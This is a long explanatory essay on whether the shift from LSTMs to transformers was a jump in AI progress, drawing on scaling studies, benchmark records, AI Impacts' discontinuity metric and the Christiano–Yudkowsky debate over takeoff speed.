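The LSTM's memory cell only partly solved the problem of the vanishing error signal. The signal travels back through the cell, but also through the hidden state, which the cell affects and which feeds into every gate at the next step through a matrix of weights. Along this second route, the signal can still vanish or explode. Researchers also usually cut the signal off after a fixed number of steps, as Gundlach and colleagues did.

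Separating this problem from the size of the state requires training the same network differently. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) does this. A transformer compresses the text so far into a memory vector, from which a second transformer predicts what follows. The recurrent network only has to learn to produce the next memory vector from the current one and the new token, so the error signal never has to cross a long chain of steps. A shorter second phase trains the network on its own memories so that small errors don't build up.

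On five kinds of artificial task, recurrent networks trained this way did better than those trained by the standard method, which did worse as sequences grew longer, even when they only had to retrieve one item. The networks must have had room for information that they didn't learn to keep under standard training. Even networks trained by the new method didn't solve the hardest tests of recalling which value went with which key.

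This is good evidence that the error signal was part of the problem, but the tasks were small and a transformer had already learned what to remember. However, when Khandelwal and colleagues changed how many steps back the error signal travelled, their LSTM still used about the same amount of context. The experiments on state size and training method explain gaps between networks of a given size. To explain the LSTM's lower scaling exponent, someone would have to repeat them over a wide range of compute.

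### Removing the dependence on the previous state

Recurrent networks need a state of fixed size, although designers can choose how large it is. An LSTM must also process each sequence one step at a time during training because its gates depend on the previous hidden state, but not all recurrent networks have this limitation.

Many recurrent updates have the form

$$v_t = a_t\,v_{t-1} + b_t$$

Two such steps can be merged into one:

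$$v_2 = (a_2a_1)\,v_0 + (a_2b_1 + b_2)$$

The merged step has the same form as the originals, so a GPU can merge many pairs of neighbouring steps at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. This method, called a parallel scan, takes 9 rounds for 512 tokens and 12 for 4,096. It works only if every $a_t$ and $b_t$ is known in advance. The LSTM's cell update has the right form, with the forget gate as $a_t$, but the network can't compute that gate until it has the previous hidden state.

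Feng and colleagues therefore computed the gates and the candidate from the current token alone. They also dropped the output gate and the functions that keep values within a fixed range. Their minimal LSTM is

$$h_t = f_t\,h_{t-1} + i_t\,z_t$$

where $z_t$ is again the candidate. This also simplifies the path of the error signal, which is now multiplied only by the forget gate at each step.

The drawback is that the gates in a single layer can no longer respond to what the network has read. Extra layers partly make up for this, because the second layer's input contains information about earlier tokens. On a task of remembering some tokens and ignoring others, accuracy was 38% with one layer, 86% with two and 96% with three.

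The minimal LSTM reached a test loss of 1.555 when predicting the works of Shakespeare one character at a time, against 1.547 for a transformer. That text is tiny, and the transformer eventually overfitted. Feng and colleagues had only older GPUs with 16 GB of memory, so the result provides very little evidence about scaling.

### xLSTM and its scaling study

xLSTM made similar changes and gave the network a much larger memory. Pöppel and colleagues introduced two new cells in 2024. One of them, sLSTM, keeps the connections from the hidden state to the gates, so it still has to train one step at a time. The other, mLSTM, drops those connections and stores its memory in a matrix. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives its update as

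$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,v_tk_t^{\top}, \qquad n_t = f_t\,n_{t-1} + i_t\,k_t$$

and the result of reading from it, before the output gate, as

$$\tilde h_t = \frac{C_t\,q_t}{\max(|n_t^{\top}q_t|,\,1)}$$

The key $k_t$, value $v_t$ and query $q_t$ play similar roles to those in attention. Each step adds a key-value pair to the matrix $C_t$, and multiplying the matrix by a query reads out the values whose keys resemble the query. The vector $n_t$ keeps the output on a stable scale. If keys have 64 numbers, the matrix can keep at most 64 pairs fully separate, since no more than 64 keys can be at right angles to one another. Beyond that, readouts start to mix values from different pairs. With keys of this size, the memory has 4,160 numbers, including $n_t$, whereas a vector state would have 64.

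Both cells also use exponential gates. An ordinary input gate can't exceed 1, but an exponential one can, so a new item can outweigh what is already stored. Suppose an sLSTM cell holds 0.2 with a weight of 1, the forget gate is 1 and the new candidate is 0.9. An input gate of 1 would give a weighted average of 0.55, while an input gate of $e^3$, about 20, would give 0.87.

The gates, keys and values in an mLSTM layer depend only on that layer's input, so a GPU can compute them for all positions at once. A parallel scan can then compute the memory updates.

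In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues tested how well this design scales. They trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 transformers with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of web text. Each run took between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, and all the runs together took 3.2 × 10²³, about as much as training GPT-3. Even the smallest run used far more compute than Gundlach and colleagues used to train their largest LSTM.

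At every compute budget, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best transformer. When the team varied model size at fixed budgets, the best xLSTM was larger than the best transformer and trained on a similar number of tokens. The best models of both kinds fell close to a single line when plotted by size and loss, which suggests that an xLSTM isn't much better than a transformer of the same size. The xLSTM does less arithmetic per token, so the same budget can train a larger model.

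Some of that saving comes from the main comparison's use of long sequences, at 8,192 tokens each. By the usual operation counts, attention over that many tokens adds about two thirds to the other arithmetic in a transformer layer of width 1,024, and about a sixth at width 4,096. The transformer's disadvantage would be smaller with shorter sequences.

The team includes Hochreiter and other inventors of xLSTM, and its members work at Johannes Kepler University Linz and NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. They trained both architectures with the recipe from an earlier xLSTM model. Their transformers followed the design of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, without later methods for making attention more efficient. They compared the models by loss and didn't test retrieval, where a fixed-size state is most likely to hurt performance.

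These xLSTMs contain only mLSTM cells, so they have no connections from the hidden state to the gates. They are good evidence that a network with a fixed-size memory can scale well, but they resemble attention at least as much as the LSTM of 1997.

### Parallel training with LSTM-style gates

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) found a way to keep the gates' dependence on the previous state and still train in parallel. *ParaRNN* treats the hidden states for a whole passage as the unknowns in one large system of equations. The program guesses all the states, measures how far each is from the value computed from the previous state, and corrects them together using Newton's method. Each round of corrections has the form of a linear recurrence, so a parallel scan can compute it. Three rounds were enough for the networks they tested. The method does more arithmetic than a simple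 step-by-step program but ran up to 665 times as fast.

At about 7 billion parameters, the results were:

| | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba2, a recurrent network with linear updates | 8.62 |
| LSTM variant | 9.16 |
| GRU variant | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

Training the LSTM variant took roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming the standard 20 tokens per parameter. At that scale, the fits by Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of nearly 300x for a modern transformer over a plain LSTM. In this comparison, however, the LSTM variant did slightly better than the transformer.

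Danieli and colleagues modified the LSTM, however. To limit the computation the corrections required, they let each number in the state depend only on its own past and left other layers to mix the numbers. They also put the cell in place of attention in a modern transformer's framework, and added short convolutions and gated connections from Mamba. Some of the improvement probably came from these surrounding components.

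Keeping the gates' dependence on the past also has benefits. In a test of whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, single-layer versions of the team's LSTM and GRU scored 100%. A transformer scored 53% and Mamba2 51%, about what guessing would give.

Several groups extended this work in 2026. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, a thesis, studies when Newton's method converges quickly enough to be useful. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* reports training on a sequence of a million steps, with a forward and backward pass taking 52 milliseconds on four GPUs. That network had a state of only 20 numbers and modelled a physical system, so the task was very different from language modelling. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* avoids repeated corrections by combining states in a hierarchy.

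Mishra and colleagues doubt that Newton's method will be worthwhile in general, because nobody knows in advance how many rounds a new design will need. They instead train M²RNN layers step by step, but use few of them. In a 7-billion-parameter model that already combined attention with linear recurrence, they replaced one of the 40 layers with M²RNN. Perplexity on WikiText fell from 13.51 to 13.07, and training slowed by no more than 6%.

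The LSTM in use around 2017 scaled worse than the transformer in the two direct comparisons by compute. The newer results show that some recurrent networks can keep up with transformers on loss, at least up to about 10²³ FLOP. They don't show which change mattered most, because the successful designs changed both the cell and the layers around it. Networks with a fixed-size memory are still weak at exact recall, and in the tests by Mishra and colleagues, the networks with the best retrieval scores kept some attention.

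## A jump in capability or a move to a different curve

The switch to transformers did not produce a large enough jump to count as a discontinuity under the usual test, which requires a result more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. On most measures, the first record-setting transformers were between one year behind that trend and two years ahead of it. The evidence that the transformer made the trend steeper is stronger, but faster growth in training compute probably steepened it more.

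### Measuring a jump in years

The test comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. AI Impacts is a research group that looks for sudden advances in the history of technology as a guide to what AI might do. It measures a new record by how many years early it came:

$$D = \frac{x_1 - x_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

Here $x_1$ is the new record, set at time $t_1$, and $x_0$ is the previous one, set at $t_0$. The past rate $r$ is the average yearly progress from the start of the trend up to $x_0$. Suppose a score has been rising by 2 points a year, and a year after the last record someone beats it by 6 points. At the past rate, that gain would have taken three years instead of one, so $D$ is 2.

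A result with $D$ above 10 is a moderate discontinuity, and one above 100 is a large one. Because of the subtraction at the end, catching up to the earlier trend doesn't count. If a field makes no progress for twenty years and then makes twenty years' worth at once, $D$ is zero. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

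This test mostly ignores two other ways a trend can change. One is a level shift. If the score in the example went back to rising by 2 points a year after the 6-point step, the shift would be two years, which is too small to count. The other is a change in slope. If the score started rising by 3 points a year instead of 2, the first new result would be only half a year early, but after ten years the score would be five years ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts generally starts a new, faster trend at the third point, so later results on the steeper line don't count as discontinuities.

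Land speed records had a change of this kind. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), their growth rate rose from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year soon after the first jet-propelled car. Yet no record was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series. When the researchers split the series into several lines, four records passed that ten-year threshold, with jumps of 12 to 25 years.

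Ten years of progress is a demanding threshold for a jump in a fast-moving field. Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 20 had at least one jump that large, although the group had picked trends that looked likely to have one. Neither of the two AI trends, image recognition and chess ratings, had such a jump.

The closest parallel to the transformer is AlexNet, an image recognition neural network. In 2012 it mislabelled 16.4% of the images in the ImageNet competition, where every other team since 2010 had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this jump equalled 3 years of progress at the earlier rate if measured by the error rate, 4 years if measured by its logarithm and 6 years if measured by its reciprocal. The earlier trend covers only two years, which is too short to show which of these measures is right.

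### Translation records

These are the best BLEU scores on WMT's 2014 test sentences, with training compute where Vaswani and colleagues estimated it:

| Date | System | Architecture | German | French | FLOP, German | FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2014 | Phrase-based systems | – | 20.7 | 37.0 | – | – |
| Late 2014 | Ensemble | LSTM | – | 37.5 | – | – |
| August 2015 | Ensemble | LSTM with attention | 23.0 | – | – | – |
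| June 2016 | Deep-Att ensemble | LSTM | – | 40.4 | – | 8.0 × 10²⁰ |
| September 2016 | GNMT ensemble | LSTM | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| May 2017 | ConvS2S ensemble | Convolutional | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| June 2017 | Transformer (big) | Transformer | 28.4 | 41.0 or 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| June 2018 | Ott and colleagues | Transformer | 29.3 | 43.2 | – | – |
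| August 2018 | Transformer with synthetic data | Transformer | 35.0 | 45.6 | – | – |

The table leaves out RNMT+, the recurrent network of April 2018, because it beat the published German record by less than 0.1 points.

The German record rose from 20.7 to 26.36 in just under three years, or 1.94 points a year. A month later the transformer added another 2.04 points. That is 1.05 years of progress in 0.08 years, so the transformer was about one year early. Other baselines give other answers:

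| Trend used | German, years early | French, years early |
|---|---|---|
| All systems since mid-2014 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Single models since mid-2014 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Single neural models since late 2014 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| All systems since September 2016 | 23 | 2.5 |

The French figures use the preprint's score of 41.8. Using the conference version's score of 41.0, the transformer set no overall record and was slightly behind the trend for single models.

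The figures for single neural models are low because neural translation started out poor and improved very fast. In late 2014, a single neural model scored 16.9 for German, well below the phrase-based system. By January 2017, the best one scored 26.03. Anyone who had followed only neural systems would have expected a score close to the transformer's by mid-2017.

The 23 years in the last row would pass the test for a moderate discontinuity, but it isn't a reliable estimate, and the robustness check is there to catch results like it. The rate of progress is based on two ensembles eight months apart, whose scores differ by 0.06 BLEU points. That difference is well within the noise, and at such a slow rate almost any improvement would look like years of progress.

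The choice of metric matters less. Treating BLEU as growing exponentially lowers the German figure for all systems from 1.0 to 0.8 years. Another measure is the compute needed to match an older system. Hernandez and Brown's ratios imply that this compute fell about sevenfold in the two years before GNMT and ninefold in the nine months from GNMT to the transformer. At the earlier rate, a ninefold saving would have taken 2.3 years, so by this measure the transformer came about a year and a half early.

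The scores alone also understate the transformer, because it used much less compute than the earlier ensembles.

A larger step in the scores came fourteen months later, from extra training data rather than a new architecture. Researchers at Facebook and Google had a model translate a lot of German and French text into English, then trained a transformer on the resulting sentence pairs along with the usual ones. This raised the German record by 5.7 points and the French by 2.4. Against the trend since 2014, those are jumps of about 2.5 and 1.4 years of progress.

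### Language modelling records

The records for language models are sparser. This table covers single models on the One Billion Word Benchmark and on WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia that came out in 2016:

| Date | System | Architecture | One Billion Word | WikiText-103 | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Benchmark's own baseline | Recurrent, with word counts | 51.3 | – | – |
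| February 2016 | Jozefowicz and colleagues | LSTM | 30.0 | – | about 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| December 2016 | Baseline | LSTM | – | 48.7 | – |
| December 2016 | Gated convolutional network | Convolutional | – | 37.2 | – |
| January 2017 | Shazeer and colleagues | LSTM with experts | 28.0 | – | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| March 2018 | LSTM with a cache and other added memory | LSTM | – | 29.2 | – |
| September 2018 | Transformer of Baevski and Auli | Transformer | 23.0 | 18.7 | – |
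| January 2019 | Transformer-XL | Transformer | 21.8 | 18.3 | – |
| September 2019 | Nvidia's Megatron-LM | Transformer | – | 10.8 | – |

The 2016 compute figure is for a close variant of the record model. Megatron-LM trained on a large amount of outside text, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The transformer to test is the one from September 2018, which set the record on both benchmarks:

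| Benchmark and start of trend | Years early, by loss | Years early, by perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One Billion Word, from December 2013 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| One Billion Word, from February 2016 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| WikiText-103, from the plain LSTM | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| WikiText-103, from the convolutional network | 1.8 | 1.1 |

On the One Billion Word Benchmark, the transformer's perplexity of 23.0 came later than the longer trend predicted. It was one year's worth of progress in loss, but it came 20 months after the previous single-model record. The same score would have been about seven months early in June 2017, when the architecture came out. An ensemble of LSTMs had already reached 23.7 in 2016, so the best score including ensembles hardly improved in two and a half years.

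The drop on WikiText-103, from 29.2 to 18.7, looks much more like a break. But progress on that benchmark was already fast, and the earlier trend covered only 15 months. As with AlexNet, the history is too short for a confident answer.

Models had also grown. Using their fitted scaling law, Ho and colleagues attributed 79% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and Baevski and Auli's transformer to the larger number of parameters, and 21% to better algorithms. The split is rough because, for this calculation, their model assumes that algorithms improved smoothly over time and has no separate term for the transformer.

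### What "almost two years" means

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, the research organisation where many of Ho's co-authors worked. It summarises the paper they wrote with Ho as finding that the transformer was worth almost two years of algorithmic progress.

That figure comes from the estimated 7.2x compute-equivalent gain. Ho and colleagues put the gain from all algorithmic improvements over about nine years at roughly 20,000x. On a logarithmic scale, 7.2x is about 20% of 20,000x, and 20% of nine years is 1.8 years. The confidence interval for the gain, 3.3x to 45.7x, corresponds to 1.1 to 3.5 years.

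Two years of algorithmic progress is less than two years of progress in language models, because developers were also spending more on compute. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute doubled every six months, while better algorithms halved the compute needed every eight. Together, these trends are equivalent to multiplying compute by about 11 each year. Against that combined rate, the same gains are worth much less time:

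| Compute-equivalent gain | Years of algorithmic progress | Years of all progress |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2x (Ho and colleagues) | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 77x (Gundlach and colleagues, at 2017 compute) | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 352x (Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 compute) | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 33,000x | 10 | 4.3 |

The transformer would have needed a gain of about 33,000x when it was introduced to count as a ten-year discontinuity in algorithms, and no published estimate is near that figure.

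These conversions are circular because the eight-month halving time covers 2012 to 2023, which includes the transformer. AI Impacts instead measures a new result against the rate of progress before it. If algorithms improved more slowly before 2017, the transformer would be worth more years of progress.

Ho and colleagues looked for such a change by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff year. With the cutoff at the start of 2017, progress was much faster afterwards, but with most other cutoffs the difference was marginal. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, though they could have missed a smaller one with the data they had. They also fitted the trend to non-transformers alone and got a halving time of 8.8 months, close to the overall figure. But the confidence interval was too wide to be useful, since it included negative values, which would mean algorithms had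 got worse.

### Why a steeper curve looks small at first

One participant in the forecasting debate argued that a graph of perplexity over time shows no real jump when the transformer appeared. At most the line bends, by less than a factor of two, and even that bend might come from a change in how the graph's makers measured progress.

The scaling experiments described earlier give a similar figure. In the fits by Gundlach and colleagues, the exponent is 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, a ratio of 1.39. If compute grows at the same steady rate for both, the transformer's loss above the floor falls 1.39 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. An LSTM developer would need almost 17 months of compute growth to match the improvement a transformer developer makes in 12.

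A difference like that builds up slowly. This table assumes that the two curves meet in year 0 and that compute then grows 4.1-fold a year, which is the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models:

| Years after the curves meet | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Years the LSTM is behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 0 |
| 1 | 1.7x | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5.2x | 1.2 |
| 6 | 27x | 2.3 |
| 10 | 240x | 3.9 |

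The gains here are measured relative to the transformer's budget. In year 1, a researcher comparing the two architectures would find a modest improvement, about the size of many that don't hold up. By year 10, the LSTM would need 240 times the compute to match the transformer, which few developers could afford. Yet it would be less than four years behind, because budgets were growing so fast. So people can agree on the experiments and still disagree about whether the change was large, depending on whether they measure it in compute or in years.

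The fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, far below the training budgets of 2017. If the fits are right, transformers were already much more compute-efficient than LSTMs when they were introduced, and their advantage grew with compute. That initial advantage is the 77x in the earlier table. In translation, though, transformers reduced compute by only 5x to 7x compared with single LSTM systems, and better-trained recurrent networks later closed the gap in quality.

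Faster growth in compute steepens the line, as a better exponent does. Google's large LSTM of 2016 and the first GPT used about the same amount of compute, but between GPT and GPT-3 compute grew about 85-fold a year. With the fitted exponents and compute growing at the ordinary rate of 4.1-fold a year, the LSTM's loss above the floor falls by 9% a year and the transformer's by 12%. With 85-fold growth, they fall by 26% and 34%. So on these fits, an LSTM with 85-fold growth in compute would have improved faster than a transformer with ordinary growth. This extrapolates the fits a long way, and developers might not have spent so much on LSTMs.

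### Progress without any new inventions

A steeper curve also makes it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only make them bigger. Someone who measures against the LSTM will find that algorithms became another ten times as efficient between 2018 and 2025, or about 39% a year, although nobody invented anything new.

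Gundlach and colleagues do the same with their fitted curves. They take a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary dense transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, the same models always show a 2x gain, so the yearly progress is zero.

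Even the 63% depends on the starting compute budget. With the published exponents and compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the gain over the LSTM rises by 48% a year if the starting budget is the LSTM's and by 73% if it is the transformer's.

The figure of zero also depends on assuming that a mixture of experts gives the same 2x saving at every scale. Forethought cites two studies that found larger savings, 7x at 10²² FLOP in one and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, and in both the saving grew with compute. If those studies are right, the models did improve relative to dense transformers, but once again partly because they got bigger. Forethought also compares progress with and without growth in compute, using the higher estimates in the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, and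 about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the gain at fixed compute came from the transformer itself.

Byrnes concludes that Epoch AI's eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind, and that learning-algorithm improvements since 2018, apart from the transformer and its settings, add up to perhaps 10x.

One comparison seems to be evidence against this. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. That is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or a halving every nine months. The switch from LSTMs can't account for any of this reduction, because both models are transformers.

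Byrnes suggests that the 600x could consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from better data, 5x from better learning algorithms and 2.5x from better use of the chips. These are guesses, but they show that the comparison is compatible with slow progress in algorithms. Without the cheaper hardware, the cost would have halved about every 13 months. Training on educational text also improves scores on these tasks more than it would on a perplexity benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about the trend that Ho and colleagues measured.

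### Jump, slope change or ordinary progress

People who call the switch a jump are right that transformers had part of their advantage from the start. In June 2017 a single transformer beat every previously published ensemble at English-to-German translation. A lead of about a year is far less than ten years, but it matters a great deal to a company competing on translation quality. It is a mistake, though, to add the later gains to the first one, as if the whole gap between a 2017 LSTM and GPT-3 had opened in a single step.

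The record scores support the view that the transformer was ordinary progress. GNMT was also about seven months ahead of the German trend in 2016, and the synthetic training data of 2018 brought a bigger jump than the transformer did. But a steady trend doesn't mean that the methods behind it were interchangeable. The records might have levelled off without the transformer, and we can't tell from the trend whether another method would have kept them rising.

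The controlled experiments best fit the view that transformers were a move to a steeper curve, at least when compared with a plain LSTM that predicts text from its own memory. This view also explains why the gap was small in some early comparisons and much larger later. Record scores can't confirm it, because architecture, model size and compute all changed between 2018 and 2020. The evidence therefore comes mostly from small experiments that researchers ran years after the field had switched to transformers.

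## What the switch says about sudden progress: the dispute and the counterfactual

The switch from LSTMs to transformers became a test case in an argument about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, expects this to happen gradually. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year, though in 2021 he gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a sudden change.

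According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a gradual takeoff lets researchers test AI that is slightly weaker than the dangerous kind, and governments can see what is coming. In a sudden takeoff, safety methods have to be ready before anyone can test them, and whoever builds the first dangerous system may control the outcome.

The early history of the switch fits Christiano's view better, and the later history fits Yudkowsky's. One claim on Yudkowsky's side, that language models would have stalled without the transformer, is plausible for plain LSTMs but much less so for the field as a whole, because researchers in 2017 had several other designs that came close to it.

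### Christiano's fourfold threshold

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this on the chat platform Discord in September 2021. Christiano's reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. When many people are trying to improve something valuable, they find most of the possible improvements in small pieces.
2. An innovation, in his sense, is an advance that took little work compared with all the earlier work on the same problem.
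3. As a field grows, a small team becomes less likely to find an innovation that puts it far ahead of everyone else.
4. Large gains from single ideas should therefore become rarer. By 2021 he would have been surprised by a clever idea that did more good than spending four times as much on compute, and he expected that threshold to keep falling.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, made the first point in statistical terms. He argued that when thousands or millions of people contribute, no single idea matters much to the total, and progress averages out. A huge algorithmic leap just as AI reached human level would be a coincidence on top of everything else that might speed up progress at that point.

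Christiano at first ruled out the transformer as a counterexample because he thought its effect was too small. He added that he would be surprised by an innovation that made a previously unscalable method scale. On 24 September, Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have passed the fourfold threshold in the year it came out. Christiano guessed that it probably wouldn't have, then looked at the translation results in the 2017 paper and read them as savings of about 100x for German and 10x for French. He accepted this as evidence against his view, but only as one data point among many, and still predicted that such gains would become rarer.

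He may have conceded too much, because in a like-for-like comparison the transformer used 5 to 7 times less GPU time and perhaps only 3 or 4 times less arithmetic, which is close to his threshold. Yudkowsky himself had suggested checking the claim, and the participant who checked it found it poorly supported.

In language modelling, by contrast, the fits by Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of 29x for an LSTM with a typical 2017 budget, far above the threshold. But nobody had made that comparison in 2017, so the result couldn't have surprised anyone then.

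### Yudkowsky's expectation of more such gains

Yudkowsky thought researchers had yet to find many ideas comparable to the transformer, and that human-level AI would need at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four. He also thought the first version of such an idea might work only slightly better than existing methods, partly because its inventors could afford less compute than the largest companies. A couple of years later, after others had worked out the details, it might be 4x or 10x as efficient.

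Language modelling developed in much this way. In 2018 LSTMs were still close to transformers in some comparisons and ahead in others, but by 2020 no recurrent model rivalled GPT-3. Yudkowsky noticed that Christiano could claim such a history as support for his view, since the later refinements would count as ordinary incremental progress. But refinements explain little of the transformer's later gain. The modern components that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced the compute needed by only 1.33x in total, and in their fits most of the gain comes from greater compute.

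One of Yudkowsky's guesses was too strong. He thought the best methods from before the transformer would probably fail outright or level off if scaled up to the size of the first GPT. But Google's large LSTM of 2016 had already used about as much compute as GPT, and it set a record. Christiano replied that any method pushed far beyond the scale it was developed for works worse than one that people keep adjusting.

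Yudkowsky also argues that smooth graphs don't rule out sudden change. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper when it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely when it goes from 66 to 200. The slight bend in language-modelling loss after 2017 therefore doesn't settle how suddenly useful abilities appeared.

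The two also looked for predictions they could bet on. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would fit his view better than Christiano's if it came before AI had much effect on the world economy. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky guessed a 40% to 65% chance of a proof before the end of the world. These forecasts were too close for the result to be strong evidence for either view. The result also wouldn't directly show whether one architecture can suddenly overtake another.

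### Whether LSTMs had stopped absorbing compute

After the debate appeared online, Gwern, an independent writer on AI, objected to Christiano's original dismissal of the transformer. Gwern argued that LSTMs and transformers belonged to separate families of methods, and that only the second could make good use of more compute. Gwern wrote that hardly anyone had seen an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, because LSTMs worked poorly beyond that size.

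Gwern argues that without transformers, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3, seen little benefit and given up. The field would have gone on training small recurrent networks. Computers would have kept improving, so anyone who discovered the transformer later would have had more unused compute to draw on.

The claim about size is wrong as stated, since Google's large LSTM of 2016 and the one in OpenAI Five both had more than 100 million parameters in their recurrent layers alone. Recurrent layers that large were rare, but this may be either because LSTMs had stopped improving or because researchers lost interest in them once transformers looked better. The comparison by Kaplan and colleagues, which Gwern cited, can't show which explanation is right, because it gives no exponent for LSTMs.

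Gwern also made a rough estimate from the speech study by Droppo and Elibol, whose exponents were 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. Going from the speech models' compute to GPT-3's is a 36,400-fold increase. If the two architectures start level, the extra compute $x$ that the LSTM then needs satisfies

$$(36{,}400\,x)^{0.167} = 36{,}400^{0.197}$$

so $x$ is between 6 and 7. Gwern regarded this as a lower bound, because the speech models were already close to the lowest possible loss. A factor of 6 or 7 would have made a recurrent GPT-3 expensive, but a large company could have paid for it.

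The text experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply a much greater handicap for LSTMs. If their fits hold at GPT-3's scale of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a plain LSTM trained with that much compute would only match a 2017-style transformer trained with about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is slightly more than BERT-Large used and less than the upper estimate for GPT-2. To match GPT-3, the LSTM would need about 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take roughly six more years of compute growth at the ordinary rate of 4.1-fold a year.

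These figures could be far off, since the largest LSTM in the experiment used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP. But they are consistent with Gwern's suspicion that a recurrent GPT-3 might have worked less well than GPT-2. The loss would have kept falling, though perhaps too slowly to persuade anyone to pay for the next model.

Christiano accepted that transformers had a large impact. He replied that a takeoff would be sudden if people were doing advanced AI research with 10³⁰ FLOP, were still using methods that failed at 10²⁵, and then found one more than ten times as efficient. But if the old method fails at about the scale people are already using, there isn't a huge amount of extra compute that the new one can immediately use.

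There was some compute in reserve in 2019, however. Training OpenAI Five had used about 30 times the upper estimate for GPT-2, and GPT-3 needed only about five times as much as OpenAI Five. So when OpenAI scaled up the compute for its language models at least 150-fold in 15 months, all but the last factor of five only brought them to a level it had already reached with OpenAI Five. This supports Gwern's point about unused compute.

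Christiano expected such reserves to shrink as spending grew. He said that a hundredfold increase to $1 million is easy, one to $100 million is harder, and one to $10 billion will happen only for the most important tasks.

### What could have replaced the transformer

Gwern thought history had already shown what would happen without transformers, since nobody came up with a recurrent network that scaled as well. Christiano replied that one can't observe a counterfactual by looking at what happened. After 2017, researchers had a good alternative to recurrence, so they had less reason to improve it. When some researchers returned to recurrence in the 2020s, xLSTM and other new recurrent designs kept up with transformers on loss, though they borrowed a good deal from them.

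Christiano also asked whether Gwern was imagining a world where attention never caught on after 2014, or one where people used attention with recurrent networks but nobody tried self-attention. The first world is very different from the real one, in which Google Translate already depended on attention by 2016. The second is closer, and Christiano thought the step from there to the transformer was small. He described the intellectual history as roughly taking the LSTM out of an LSTM with attention.

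Without self-attention, the obvious course would have been to keep the LSTM and improve everything around it. RNMT+ shows that this would have been enough for translation at 2018 scale. It might not have been enough for language models, but nobody has measured how well an LSTM with attention scales on long text.

Convolutional networks were the other main candidate. ConvS2S came out a month before the transformer and could also train on all positions at once. It was clearly worse at translation than the larger transformer but better than GNMT. Another convolutional network had already beaten a plain LSTM at language modelling.

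The weakness of convolutional networks is that distant words can influence each other only through several layers. If the spacing between a layer's inputs doubles from one layer to the next, ten layers can cover 1,024 tokens, but all ten have to preserve the information from the first token. Nobody knows how well a convolutional language model would have performed with GPT-3's budget.

Self-attention wasn't new in 2017. "Attention Is All You Need" cites earlier uses in reading comprehension and summarisation, and a few models had already used attention without recurrence. Someone else could have combined these ideas within a few years, especially since a team of only eight people developed the transformer.

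*You Could've Invented Transformers* (Gwern, 2025) shows how one might arrive at the design in small steps, each solving a problem that the previous design left open. It starts from counting short runs of words and moves on to learned word vectors, then convolutions, then convolutions whose weights depend on the text. Letting every token compute its own weights for every other token gives self-attention, which Gwern calls the trickiest step.

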